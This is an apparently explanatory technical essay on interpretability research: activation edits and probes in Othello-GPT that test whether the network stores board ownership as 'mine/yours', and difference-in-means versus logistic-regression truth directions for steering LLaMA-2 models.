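In the early layers, the network is still computing the board state from the move list, so it can overwrite an edit with the original state. This would explain why, in Li and colleagues' example, the layer after an edit restored the disc on C4.

The old state can come from positions the edit doesn't change, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that someone might devise a single-layer edit that changes every position and works as well as editing several layers.

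Some evidence points to copies at earlier positions. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network on a simplified Othello in which discs never flip and players may place a disc next to any of their own. Their usual inverse-map edit failed, with an Edit Index of −0.03. When they also edited the position where the disc had entered the game, the index rose to +0.40. Scores for this variant varied widely between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

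Nanda and colleagues also found that their linear edit worked only if they applied it at enough layers. They suggest that information written by earlier layers may survive in the residual stream, or that later parts of the network may compensate for a disruption to earlier ones, which is known as the "Hydra effect".

A network that works out ownership over several layers would overwrite an edit through its normal computation, so the restored disc doesn't require a special repair mechanism. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could make the edit and then block attention to earlier positions. If the new colour survived, the network had probably been restoring the old one from the move list.

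Editing more layers isn't always better. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting the edits at layer 4, and they warn that starting earlier disturbs activations that don't yet encode the board reliably. Editing many layers also makes it harder to tell where the network uses the variable.

### Small networks

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. Probes on the first layer did about equally well in networks with one, four and eight layers.

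In the one-layer networks, the edit didn't steer the predictions. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that these networks encode the board without using it to choose moves. But the activation in a one-layer network goes straight from its only layer to the final map, as at layer 8 of the large network, so the edit would fail even if the network had used the board inside that layer. Attention could gather information about the discs, and the MLP could then use it to predict legal moves, so an edit between the two would be a fairer test.

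The network with four layers and one head per layer gave results similar to the large network's, so four heads in total were enough for a board encoding that controls the moves.

### Unused variables and badly fitted edits

Sometimes an edit fails because the network does not need the variable. Brodjian and colleagues removed flipping from Othello but kept the usual rule for placing discs. Every game then fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes decoded the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, and every kind of edit left the predictions close to those for the original board. We should expect these failures, because a network trained on this game never needs to store a disc's colour separately from its square.

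In the variant that allows placement next to one's own discs, colours do affect which moves are legal. The linear edit, the gradient edit and the inverse map all failed there as well. When Brodjian and colleagues refitted the inverse map using only activations from move 20, where they made their edits, the Edit Index rose from −0.03 to +0.86. The network therefore did have a usable encoding of colour, which the first map had missed, probably because it was a compromise between activations from many different moves. The new map worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player was to move.

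### Late in the game

Hazineh and colleagues found that their edit became less effective as the game went on. They suggest that the network may rely on "surface statistics" late in the game, because fewer continuations remain.

Nanda and colleagues found another reason to suspect this. At each layer, they used their probes to read the board and applied the network's final linear map to read the predicted moves. They recorded the first layer at which all 64 squares were right, and the first at which the top $N$ moves matched the $N$ legal ones. From about move 30, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. In some cases the probes did not recover the whole board at any layer.

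Getting all 64 squares right is a strict requirement. If a probe is 99% accurate on each square and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only $0.99^{64} \approx 53\%$ of the time. But Nanda and colleagues saw similar trends when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the discs that make each legal move possible.

A shortcut could explain the early predictions. Late in the game there are few empty squares, and most of them are legal moves. A probe can already identify the empty squares with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step in the network's first layer. Predicting every empty square, perhaps with a rough check of its neighbours, would often be enough.

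Edits still work at this stage. On 1,000 cases after move 30, Nanda and colleagues' edit reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. If the edit had no effect in some cases and worked perfectly in the rest, and the failures had typical baseline errors, they would make up about 6% of cases (0.112/1.988). The encoded discs therefore control the moves in the great majority of late positions.

Nanda and colleagues propose that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or makes a rough guess in early layers and refines it later using the board. The edits don't prove that the network uses the whole board, because they would also affect a shortcut that checks whether a neighbouring disc is MINE.

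It is doubtful that Hazineh and colleagues' edit weakened later in the game because the network had stopped using the board. They edited a single layer, and a longer game has more unedited positions from which attention can restore the old state. The cosine measure may also have contributed to the decline. Chawla and colleagues saw a similar decline when they edited single early layers to make a network follow the rules of a different Othello variant. The effect fell from about 75% of the maximum early in the game to about 30% by move 30.

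### The FLIPPED edit and partial effects

Nanda and colleagues also trained probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. The probes' F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, was about 97%. To test whether the network uses this FLIPPED variable, they picked a flipped disc at random and subtracted its FLIPPED direction from the activations. If the network uses the variable, it should then predict moves as though that disc had not been flipped. The average error fell by 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486, compared with a 96% reduction when they flipped discs using the MINE and YOURS directions.

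An average reduction of 71% could come from an edit that worked perfectly in 71% of typical cases and failed in the rest, or from one that fixed some of the moves in nearly every case. It doesn't measure how much of the computation goes through FLIPPED. A middling score also doesn't always mean partial success. At layer 8, Brodjian and colleagues' edit had an index of +0.16, well above the −0.93 of the unedited prediction, but its Edit Fidelity of −2.08 shows that it had badly damaged the output.

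The FLIPPED result is good evidence that the subtracted direction influences the moves, but weaker evidence that the network uses FLIPPED as a separate variable. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who made the last move, so it is YOURS. The FLIPPED probe's direction may therefore include part of the YOURS direction, and subtracting that part would push the disc towards MINE. An experimenter could check this by removing from the FLIPPED direction any component along the square's MINE, YOURS and EMPTY directions, then repeating the edit.

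## Whether a successful edit identifies the right board variable

In Othello-GPT, black/white labels are hard to separate from MINE/YOURS labels by editing, just as FLIPPED is hard to separate from YOURS. The gradient edit of Li and colleagues uses a black/white probe and the linear edit of Nanda and colleagues uses a MINE/YOURS probe, yet both succeed. On any single position, the two edits make the same change to the board. When White is to move, for example, turning a black disc white also turns a YOURS disc into a MINE one, so the same moves become legal. One successful flip therefore can't show which label matches what the network stores.

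The legal moves in ordinary games also don't show whether a network stores relative or absolute colours. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that stored relative colours could give exactly the same predictions as one that stored absolute colours and the player to move.

### One vector, two players to move

An experimenter can distinguish the labels by adding the same vector in positions with different players to move. This claim is based on algebra rather than a published experiment.

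As before, a disc's colour $c$ (+1 for black) is the product of $m$ (+1 for MINE) and $t$ (+1 when Black is to move), so $m = ct$ as well. Suppose the network stores $m$ along a direction $v$, so that the activation is $h = h_0 + m v$, where $h_0$ is everything else. Changing the disc's colour from $c$ to $c'$, with the same player to move, requires the edit

$$\Delta h = (m' - m)\,v = t\,(c' - c)\,v.$$

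Adding $+2v$ therefore always turns YOURS into MINE, but the resulting disc is white at one move and black at the next. If the network stored $c$ along $v$ instead, adding a fixed vector would always produce the same colour, which would be MINE at one move and YOURS at the next.

On the five-disc board from the sample game, Black has opened with C4, which turned D4 black. White can reply with C3, which turns D4 white again. D4 is YOURS after both moves. Suppose an edit adds the vector that turns D4 into MINE after the first move, then adds the same vector after the second.

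| Moves played | To move | D4 | Legal before the edit | Legal after, if the vector means "mine" | Legal after, if it means "white" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | White | black | C3, C5, E3 | B4, C5, D6, E3, F4 | B4, C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| C4, C3 | Black | white | C2, D3, E6, F5 | B2, C2, E6, F5, F6 | C2, D3, E6, F5 |

Only the second position separates the two meanings. There a "white" vector would change nothing, because D4 is already white.

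Nanda and colleagues' benchmark probably contains this comparison. Its 1,000 cases are partial games, so each player should be the one to move in many of them. If the MINE vector had a fixed absolute meaning, the edit would do nothing in about half the cases, and the average error would be around 1.4, half the null edit baseline. The average was 0.10. This is good evidence that the vector has the same relative meaning whichever player is to move, although the average combines both kinds of position.

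No published study appears to have run the direct test, which is to add one fixed "white" vector and score the results separately by whose turn it is. The closest evidence comes from probes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, where Nanda trained one linear probe to tell black from white on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered moves. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own moves and fairly accurate on the other's once he reversed its output. The two probes' directions were nearly negatives of each other.

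To see what this implies, let $d_B$ be the vector that distinguishes black from white discs when Black is to move, and $d_W$ the corresponding vector when White is. Whichever of the two applies, the disc's contribution to the activation is

$$c\,\frac{d_B + d_W}{2} + m\,\frac{d_B - d_W}{2}.$$

The first term is an absolute encoding and the second is a relative one. If $d_W = -d_B$, the absolute term vanishes. Nanda's probes come close to satisfying this condition, but a probe's weights show how to read a variable, and the network may write it along a different direction.

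His edits can't add to this evidence. They replaced the coordinate $x$ along the probe's direction with $-\gamma x$, where $\gamma$ was a strength he tuned. This reverses the variable the direction encodes, whether that is colour or owner, so the edit works equally well in either case.

A neuron that Nanda found in layer 5 is more informative. It seemed to respond to white on D1 with black on E2 at odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours at even-numbered ones. In relative terms, both cases are the same condition, that D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. This is only one neuron, but it is in the part of the network that reads the board.

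Brodjian and colleagues' refitted map worked at even-numbered moves and failed at odd ones. This also resembles a parity test, but the map replaced the whole activation, including anything that encodes the player to move, so the failure has more than one possible explanation.

### What a linear black/white probe picks up

Someone running the missing test might start with an ordinary linear probe for black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that this probe has found nothing beyond who placed each disc, even though its accuracy of about 75% suggests at least a rough encoding of colour.

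Garg summarized each move list by recording, for each square, whether anyone had played there, which player had, and how many moves ago. The summary doesn't account for captures, so it describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped. He then trained linear probes on the summary, on Othello-GPT's activations, and on both together.

| Accuracy of a linear probe on | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
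| --- | --- | --- |
| the summary | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| the activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| both | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain from adding the activations | −0.001 | 0.180 |

These numbers show that relabelling the discs hardly changed how well the summary predicted them. The new definition therefore did not succeed only because it was easier to predict, which is a concern whenever a variable is re-chosen. Nearly all the improvement came from the activations, which must therefore contain the effects of captures in a form that a linear probe can read.

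A nonlinear black/white probe reached an accuracy of 0.89. The best predictor Garg trained on the summary alone reached 0.80, so the probe closed 45% of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy. Garg trained the probe on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, so 45% is probably an underestimate. But a summary that included guesses about captures would raise the 0.80 baseline and leave less accuracy to attribute to the activations.

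Garg's method affects how to design an edit, though it doesn't test whether the network uses the board. The weight vector of a linear black/white probe trained on all moves contains almost no information about captures. If an edit along that vector failed, the poor direction would be enough to explain the failure. A fairer test would take the direction from positions where Black is to move, where it is accurate, and add it in positions where White is to move.

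### How a black/white probe can edit a relative variable

Nanda conjectured that the nonlinear probe combines the disc's owner with the player to move. This could explain why the gradient edit works through a probe for absolute colours even if the network stores relative ones. In a toy version, let $x$ be the activation's coordinate for the disc's owner and $y$ its coordinate for the player to move, and let the probe's score for "black" be their product $xy$. The gradient of the score is $(y, x)$.

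So the edit changes the owner's coordinate by an amount proportional to $y$, and the sign of the change reverses automatically when the turn passes. The probe converts the absolute colour that the experimenter supplies into a relative one.

The gradient also changes the player to move, so the edit could reverse whose turn it is instead of flipping the disc. Small steps along $(y, x)$ keep $x^2 - y^2$ constant. Starting from $(1, 2)$, with a score of 2, the edit can reach a score of −2 at $(-1, 2)$, which flips the disc. Starting from $(2, 1)$, it reaches the same score at $(2, -1)$, which leaves the disc unchanged and reverses the turn. The probe's reading of this disc changes by the same amount in both cases, but in the second its reading of every other disc's colour would reverse too.

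These numbers are only illustrative, because the real probe has a hidden layer instead of a simple product. Still, Li and colleagues' edited predictions matched a board with one flipped disc almost every time, which suggests their edits mostly changed the owner. A black/white edit can therefore succeed even if the network stores no black/white variable along any direction, as long as it stores the two ingredients.

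### Changing whose turn it is

We can also compare the labels by editing the player to move and leaving the discs unchanged. Baldwin trained linear probes for this variable, and they quickly exceeded 99% accuracy. The directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were nearly opposite, and adding one of them at a large strength switched the turn.

In a typical example, an edit after layer 1 produced almost exactly the other player's legal moves, plus two illegal ones with equally high probability. The board probes' readings did not change immediately. Over the middle layers, the network rebuilt the board with the owners swapped, but made mistakes. The edit still gave fairly coherent results when applied after layer 3.

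This is what we would expect if the network uses the player to move to work out relative colours. If it stored absolute colours and used the player to move only at the end, we would not expect the edit to disturb its representation of the board before then.

Baldwin also replaced the whole activation at the last position with one he calculated from a different game's board, labelling each square only as empty, mine or theirs. The predictions fitted the new board best when he did this after layers 4 and 5. In one example the probabilities were uneven, but the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves.

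He paired every stage of one game with every stage of another, so the player to move must have differed in roughly half the pairs. If later layers needed absolute colours, or used the turn to interpret the discs, those pairs should have produced errors. The results suggest that the relative board is mostly sufficient by the middle of the network. However, they are averages over all pairs, so they could hide a smaller such effect.

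A variable labeled "the player to move" could instead be "odd or even move", because the two agree until someone forfeits a turn. Garg notes that Othello-GPT's input doesn't mark forfeits, yet the network predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time after one. A network that tracked only whether the move was odd or even would predict for the wrong player from then on, so Othello-GPT apparently infers the forfeit from the board or the later moves.

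Whose turn it is may also matter after the network has computed the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on layer 5 to sort illegal moves by the rule they break. The probes could distinguish moves that would be legal on the other player's turn from other illegal moves. The network may work out both players' legal moves and then choose between the two sets, or these moves may be decodable without affecting the prediction. Cao and colleagues leave the edits that could decide this to future work.

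An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that an edit changes only the variable the probe was trained to read. Baldwin trained another network on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner. Probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy, compared with 93% on a network trained without the preference. Unlike the turn edit, an edit to this variable immediately changed the board reading. With some tuning, the edit could change the most probable move, but Baldwin couldn't fully reverse the preference, and the effect on moves might have come from the change to the network's representation of the board.

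The names "mine" and "yours" are well supported for the discs themselves, both by comparisons between positions with different players to move and by the effects of changing the turn. A low average error doesn't replace either kind of evidence.

### 192 directions or a few shared parts

Even with the right name, a variable can have more than one format. A linear probe for the board has 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, and nothing in the probe connects "D4 is MINE" with "D5 is MINE". Lee and colleagues trained a probe that builds all 192 from shared parts. It gives each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each state $k$ (empty, mine or yours) a vector $f_k$. A linear map $M$ turns the activation into a matrix $B$, and the score for square $s$ being in state $k$ is

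$$\ell_{s,k} = r_s^\top B f_k.$$

To flip a disc, they change $B$ by $r_s(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top$. They use the pseudo-inverse of $M$ to convert this into a change in the activation, and add a multiple of that change at every layer. Another version of the probe splits each square's vector into a row part and a column part.

On 1,000 test cases, edits made with the ordinary linear probe and both factored probes had nearly zero errors, even when they changed several discs together. Lee and colleagues tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 separately for each test case, so the result shows that a suitable strength exists for a given case, but not that one strength works for every case. It also gives no reason to prefer any of the three formats.

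The better evidence for shared parts comes from the probe's accuracy and the geometry of its vectors, not from edits. The factored probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square and two per state, about 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. A generic compression of the linear probe to the same size reached only 85%. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares adjacent to it on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% when the probe was trained on artificial activations that gave each square and state a random vector.

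Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself combines square and colour vectors. With 64 numbers per square, the factored probe is just the linear probe rewritten. They also point out that the factors aren't unique, because a change in one can cancel a change in another. For example, for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $B$ by $AB$ and every $r_s$ by $(A^{-1})^\top r_s$ leaves all the scores unchanged.

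The edit can change, however, because the pseudo-inverse introduces an extra factor of $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ into the change to $B$. A rotation does not change the edit, but stretching some coordinates of the square vectors more than others does. Two factored probes can therefore give the same outputs on every activation but produce different edits.

A similar ambiguity affects ordinary linear probes. Adding the same vector $q$ to a square's MINE, YOURS and EMPTY weights doesn't change the probe's probabilities, because all three scores change by the same amount. But an edit along the MINE weights now includes $q$. Only the differences between the weights, such as MINE minus YOURS, stay the same, so they are safer to edit along.

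### Directions from another game

Chawla and colleagues tested how closely a direction must match the one that the network uses, in networks trained on two games at once. One pair combined ordinary Othello with a variant in which players place discs next to their own and captured discs disappear. The researchers trained separate board probes for each game, then edited boards in one game with the other game's directions.

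The borrowed directions worked almost as well as the matching ones, although their average cosine similarity was only about 0.67 (an angle of about 48°). If both vectors have length 1, adding the borrowed one with strength $\alpha$ changes the matching probe's score by $0.67\alpha$ and also adds a component of length $0.74\alpha$ perpendicular to the matching direction. Evidently the useful part was large enough and the perpendicular part did little harm.

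Chawla and colleagues used a strength of 5 at all eight layers throughout, so they didn't tune the strength case by case to make the borrowed directions work. They warn that editing every layer may push harder than necessary, and a weaker edit might have shown a larger difference. As it stands, the result suggests that a successful edit identifies the direction only roughly.

In another pair, both games had the same rules but used different tokens for the squares. The similarity between matching directions was about 0.03, no better than chance, but a suitable rotation raised it to 0.98. Applying one rotation to the activations at any of the first seven layers made the network continue an ordinary game with the corresponding moves of the renamed game. A single network can thus represent the same board variable along almost unrelated directions, while the directions for different variables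 keep nearly the same arrangement relative to each other.

Some move lists are legal both in Othello and in the variant where a capture flips only the two outermost discs, but lead to different boards in the two games. A board edit works about equally well with either game's probe, so its success doesn't show whether the edited variable is "D4 is mine in Othello" or "D4 is mine in the variant".

The difference still affects the network's predictions. The more often the two games disagreed about a square's disc, the more the probe directions for that square differed, and at the last layer this frequency explained 95% of the variation. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of rules to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5, and they steered it on move lists that fitted both games. Before steering, ordinary Othello moves received 0.48 of the probability on moves legal in only one game. Steering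 in one direction raised this share to 0.68, and steering in the other lowered it to 0.01.

Removing the circuit slightly reduced the total probability on legal moves, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An average over all positions would mostly hide such a difference, so an experimenter choosing between two candidate variables has to edit positions where the variables imply different moves.

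## Shifting truth directions in LLaMA-2

Negation makes truth hard to locate in a language model, much as the alternating turn makes disc colour hard to locate in Othello-GPT. Probes trained on affirmative statements ("The city of Paris is in France") often fail on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in France"). In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but almost perfectly wrong on negated ones, scoring false ones higher than true ones.

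A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so these probes must have been reading something systematic. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest a feature such as "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, which makes the affirmative statement true and the negated one false. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The association is then

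$$a = \tau p,$$

which has the same form as the equation for a disc's colour, $c = mt$. On affirmative statements $a$ and $\tau$ are equal, so no amount of affirmative training data can tell a probe which of them to read.

### Two ways to separate truth from polarity

Marks and Tegmark kept the label "true" and changed the training data, adding the negation of every statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, instead split the signal into a general truth direction $t_G$ and a direction $t_P$ whose sign depends on polarity. With $\mu$ for the average activation of a set of statements, their model is

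$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along $t_G + t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. When a difference-in-means probe from affirmative statements is applied to negated ones, the gap between its scores for true and false statements is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

The probe is inverted if $t_P$ is longer, useless if they are equally long, and correct if $t_G$ is longer. Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage of the computation, not a fixed property of the model.

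Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model. City statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally along a common direction. The directions also depended on model size, since "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but along a common one in the 70B model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise argues that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe.

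Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves the problem if Bürger and colleagues' model is right. With equal numbers of each, the $t_P$ terms cancel and the difference in means is $2t_G$.

Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a lie detector, but did not edit any activations. Their evidence for the direction is that it classifies new kinds of statement well. The code for reproducing their results, sciai-lab's *Truth is Universal*, computes activations, learns directions and trains classifiers, but has no script for editing activations. *Social Priors* (2026) has since found that $t_G$ separates true from false perfectly in Qwen3-32B, within affirmative and within negated statements, but this is also a decoding result. Marks and Tegmark do provide a causal test.

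### Finding the activations to edit

Marks and Tegmark first used interchange edits on whole activations, a technique usually called patching, to find where a statement's truth might be stored. Their prompt contained a true statement about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi, each with its label, and then the unlabelled claim that Chicago is in Canada. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the last claim true. They recorded the activations on the Toronto prompt and copied them into the Chicago run one at a time, for every layer and token position. After each copy they measured

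$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$$

for the model's next token.

Three groups of activations had a large effect in the 13B model. One probably encoded the city's name. Another already contained the answer, since the model's final linear map turned it directly into words like "true". The third was at the last word of the statement and the period after it. Marks and Tegmark guessed that this group stored the truth of the whole statement, and they edited it in the main experiment.

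Patching gives better evidence for where to intervene than for what the activation there represents. Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it, so the activation at the period could equally have carried the association between Toronto and Canada. The location is also less certain for the 70B model, where the period seemed to summarize statements about cities but not the Spanish translations that Marks and Tegmark later used to test their edits.

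### How far to push

They trained probes on one topic, mostly cities or comparisons of numbers, and tested the edits on another, the meanings of Spanish words. A direction that encoded only something about cities should have little effect on statements about Spanish words. The test prompt gave two labelled examples, that "fruta" means "goat" (FALSE) and that "carne" means "meat" (TRUE), followed by a new statement about a Spanish word and the phrase "This statement is:".

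To choose the strength of the edit, they scaled each probe's direction so that adding it once would turn the average false statement into the average true one, according to that probe. Let $\mu^-$ and $\mu^+$ be the mean activations of false and true training statements, and let $\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. A probe with weight vector $w$ then gives the edit

$$\theta = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

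For the difference-in-means probe, $w = \delta$, so $\theta = \delta$. For any other probe, $\theta$ is the projection of $\delta$ onto $w$, and its length is $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. The larger this angle, the shorter the edit, so edits from different probes can differ in length as well as direction.

They added $\theta$ to every activation in the chosen group when the input statement was false, and subtracted it when the statement was true. The residual stream carries each shift forward to later layers, so the total shift can be several times $\theta$. The scaling of $\theta$ fixes the size of each shift but doesn't guarantee that the final activation resembles that of an average true statement.

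### The normalized indirect effect

The score compares the effect of an edit with the natural gap between true and false statements. Let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, with a superscript for whether the statements are really true (+) or false (−) and an asterisk for edited runs. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) of turning false into true is

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false→true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-},$$

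and for the opposite edit it is

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{true→false}} = \frac{PD^+_* - PD^+}{PD^- - PD^+}.$$

Suppose that a model gives the following average probabilities, which are invented.

| Statements | P(TRUE) | P(FALSE) | PD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, unedited | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| False, unedited | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.55 |
| False, with $\theta$ added | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The natural gap is 0.65 + 0.55 = 1.20. The edit raises the score of false statements by 0.35 + 0.55 = 0.90, so the NIE is 0.90/1.20 = 0.75. An NIE of 0 means the edit changed nothing, so the measure already includes the null edit baseline. The NIE exceeds 1 if the edited false statements score higher than true ones.

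In this example, an NIE of 0.13 would raise the average only from −0.55 to about −0.39, so FALSE would still be the more likely answer on average. The two answers would be equally likely on average at an NIE of about 0.46.

A moderate NIE can also come from an edit that simply damages the activation. If the damage left the model with no preference between the two words, $PD$ would be 0 for all edited statements. The NIEs would then be 0.46 and 0.54, although adding and subtracting the direction had the same effect. The two scores together are more informative, because

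$$PD^-_* - PD^+_* = (\text{NIE}_{\text{false→true}} + \text{NIE}_{\text{true→false}} - 1)\,(PD^+ - PD^-).$$

If they sum to more than 1, the edited false statements get a higher score for TRUE than the edited true ones, so the model's answers have swapped. An edit that only makes the model less sensitive to the statement can't do this. A sum below 1 could come from that kind of edit or from a weak but well-aimed one.

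### Why logistic regression tilts away from truth

Marks and Tegmark compared the difference-in-means direction with the weights from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. The two can differ even when the data are clean. Suppose the activations have two entries, and truth adds or subtracts (1, 0). Another feature $f$, which has nothing to do with truth, adds $f$ times (1, 1), with $f$ equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2. The activation is

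$$h = \tau(1, 0) + f(1, 1) = (\tau + f,\; f).$$

True statements have activations (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and false ones have (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The first entry alone doesn't reliably indicate truth, because $f$ can outweigh $\tau$. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes $f$ and leaves $\tau$. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1, −1) because they separate the two classes by the widest margin. These weights point 45° away from the direction along which truth is written.

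Averaging also removes $f$, because $f$ averages to zero in each class. The mean activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference, (2, 0), points exactly along the truth direction.

| | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy as a probe | 100% | 67% |
| Scaled edit $\theta$ | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Change in $\tau$ | +2 | +2 |
| Change in $f$ | −1 | 0 |

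The third row may look odd, because both edits change $\tau$ by the full amount. The logistic regression edit equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so it turns false into true but also disturbs the unrelated feature. Its effect depends on how later layers read the activation. If they also subtract the second entry from the first, the edit has its full effect. If they read only the first entry, it has half the effect of the difference-in-means edit, because it raises that entry by 1 instead of 2. In general, this fraction is $\cos^2\varphi$, so a tilt of about 69° would reduce the effect to 13%.

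Real activations have thousands of entries, so the direction found by logistic regression can tilt in far more ways, especially toward directions where the activations vary little. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an earlier study that shifted activations by a difference in means, also warned that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that makes a model's text more truthful.

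For classifying new statements from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference in means to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. They prove that, for normally distributed data with the same covariance in both classes, this is the direction that logistic regression finds. The two methods can therefore agree about the best way to read truth, while only the uncorrected $\delta$ gives the direction for changing it.

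The sketch also shows why $\delta$ is a better direction to remove. Deleting the (1, 0) component leaves only $f$, which contains no information about truth. Deleting the (1, −1) component leaves $\tau + 2f$ along the other diagonal, and a new probe could still use this to classify two-thirds of statements correctly.

All of this depends on $f$ being unrelated to truth. If true training statements had a higher average $f$ than false ones, the difference in means would include a multiple of (1, 1). In affirmative data, close association is higher on average for true statements, so the training data must still include negated statements to cancel its contribution to the difference in means.

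### How well the edits worked

The table below gives the NIEs for the Spanish test statements.

| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
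| Cities and their negations | difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
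| Probable and improbable text | difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model with city statements, the difference-in-means edit reproduced most of the natural gap in both directions, while the logistic regression edit reproduced very little of it. The probes had very similar accuracy on the same Spanish statements, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown which direction to edit along. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) shifted a premise along such directions and checked whether a related hypothesis then moved along the same direction. Their results suggest that the directions have some causal effect on how a model judges the hypothesis. However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common probing methods failed to give a truth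 direction that was reliable and carried over to new data.

For the 70B model, the choice of method matters much less. Difference in means does better on false→true, though its lead is clear only when the training data include negated city statements. Logistic regression does slightly better on true→false with either set of city data. Marks and Tegmark don't explain why the gap between the methods shrinks.

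In the 70B model, true→false edits also work better than false→true edits for every direction that came from true and false statements. This may be because the edits do some general damage and the model tends to call a damaged statement false, which would help true→false edits and hinder the others. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because the two NIEs always sum to well over 1 for these directions. Marks and Tegmark don't report a comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much of the asymmetry comes from damage.

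Adding negated city statements helped, as expected, raising the difference-in-means scores in the 13B model from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97. But adding "smaller than" to "larger than" statements lowered the scores from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, even though it made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

The scaling of the edit might explain this. In the 13B model, the two kinds of comparison separate true from false in nearly opposite directions, so their differences in means mostly cancel. The remaining vector may point in a good direction for classifying statements, but it is short, so the edit is small. In the 70B model, the two kinds separate along a common direction, so little cancels, and adding "smaller than" statements barely changed the scores. If this explanation is right, lengthening the edit in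 the 13B model should restore most of its effect.

### A direction for probable text

True statements are often more probable than false ones, so a truth probe might be detecting how probable text is rather than whether it is true. To check this, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of text that makes no factual claims. Each passage ended with either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, according to an earlier 13B model. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of passage apart and used the resulting directions as a control.

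These probes generalized poorly as truth classifiers. They did well on affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. The correlation is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model still assigns a high probability to "France", even though that word would make the statement false.

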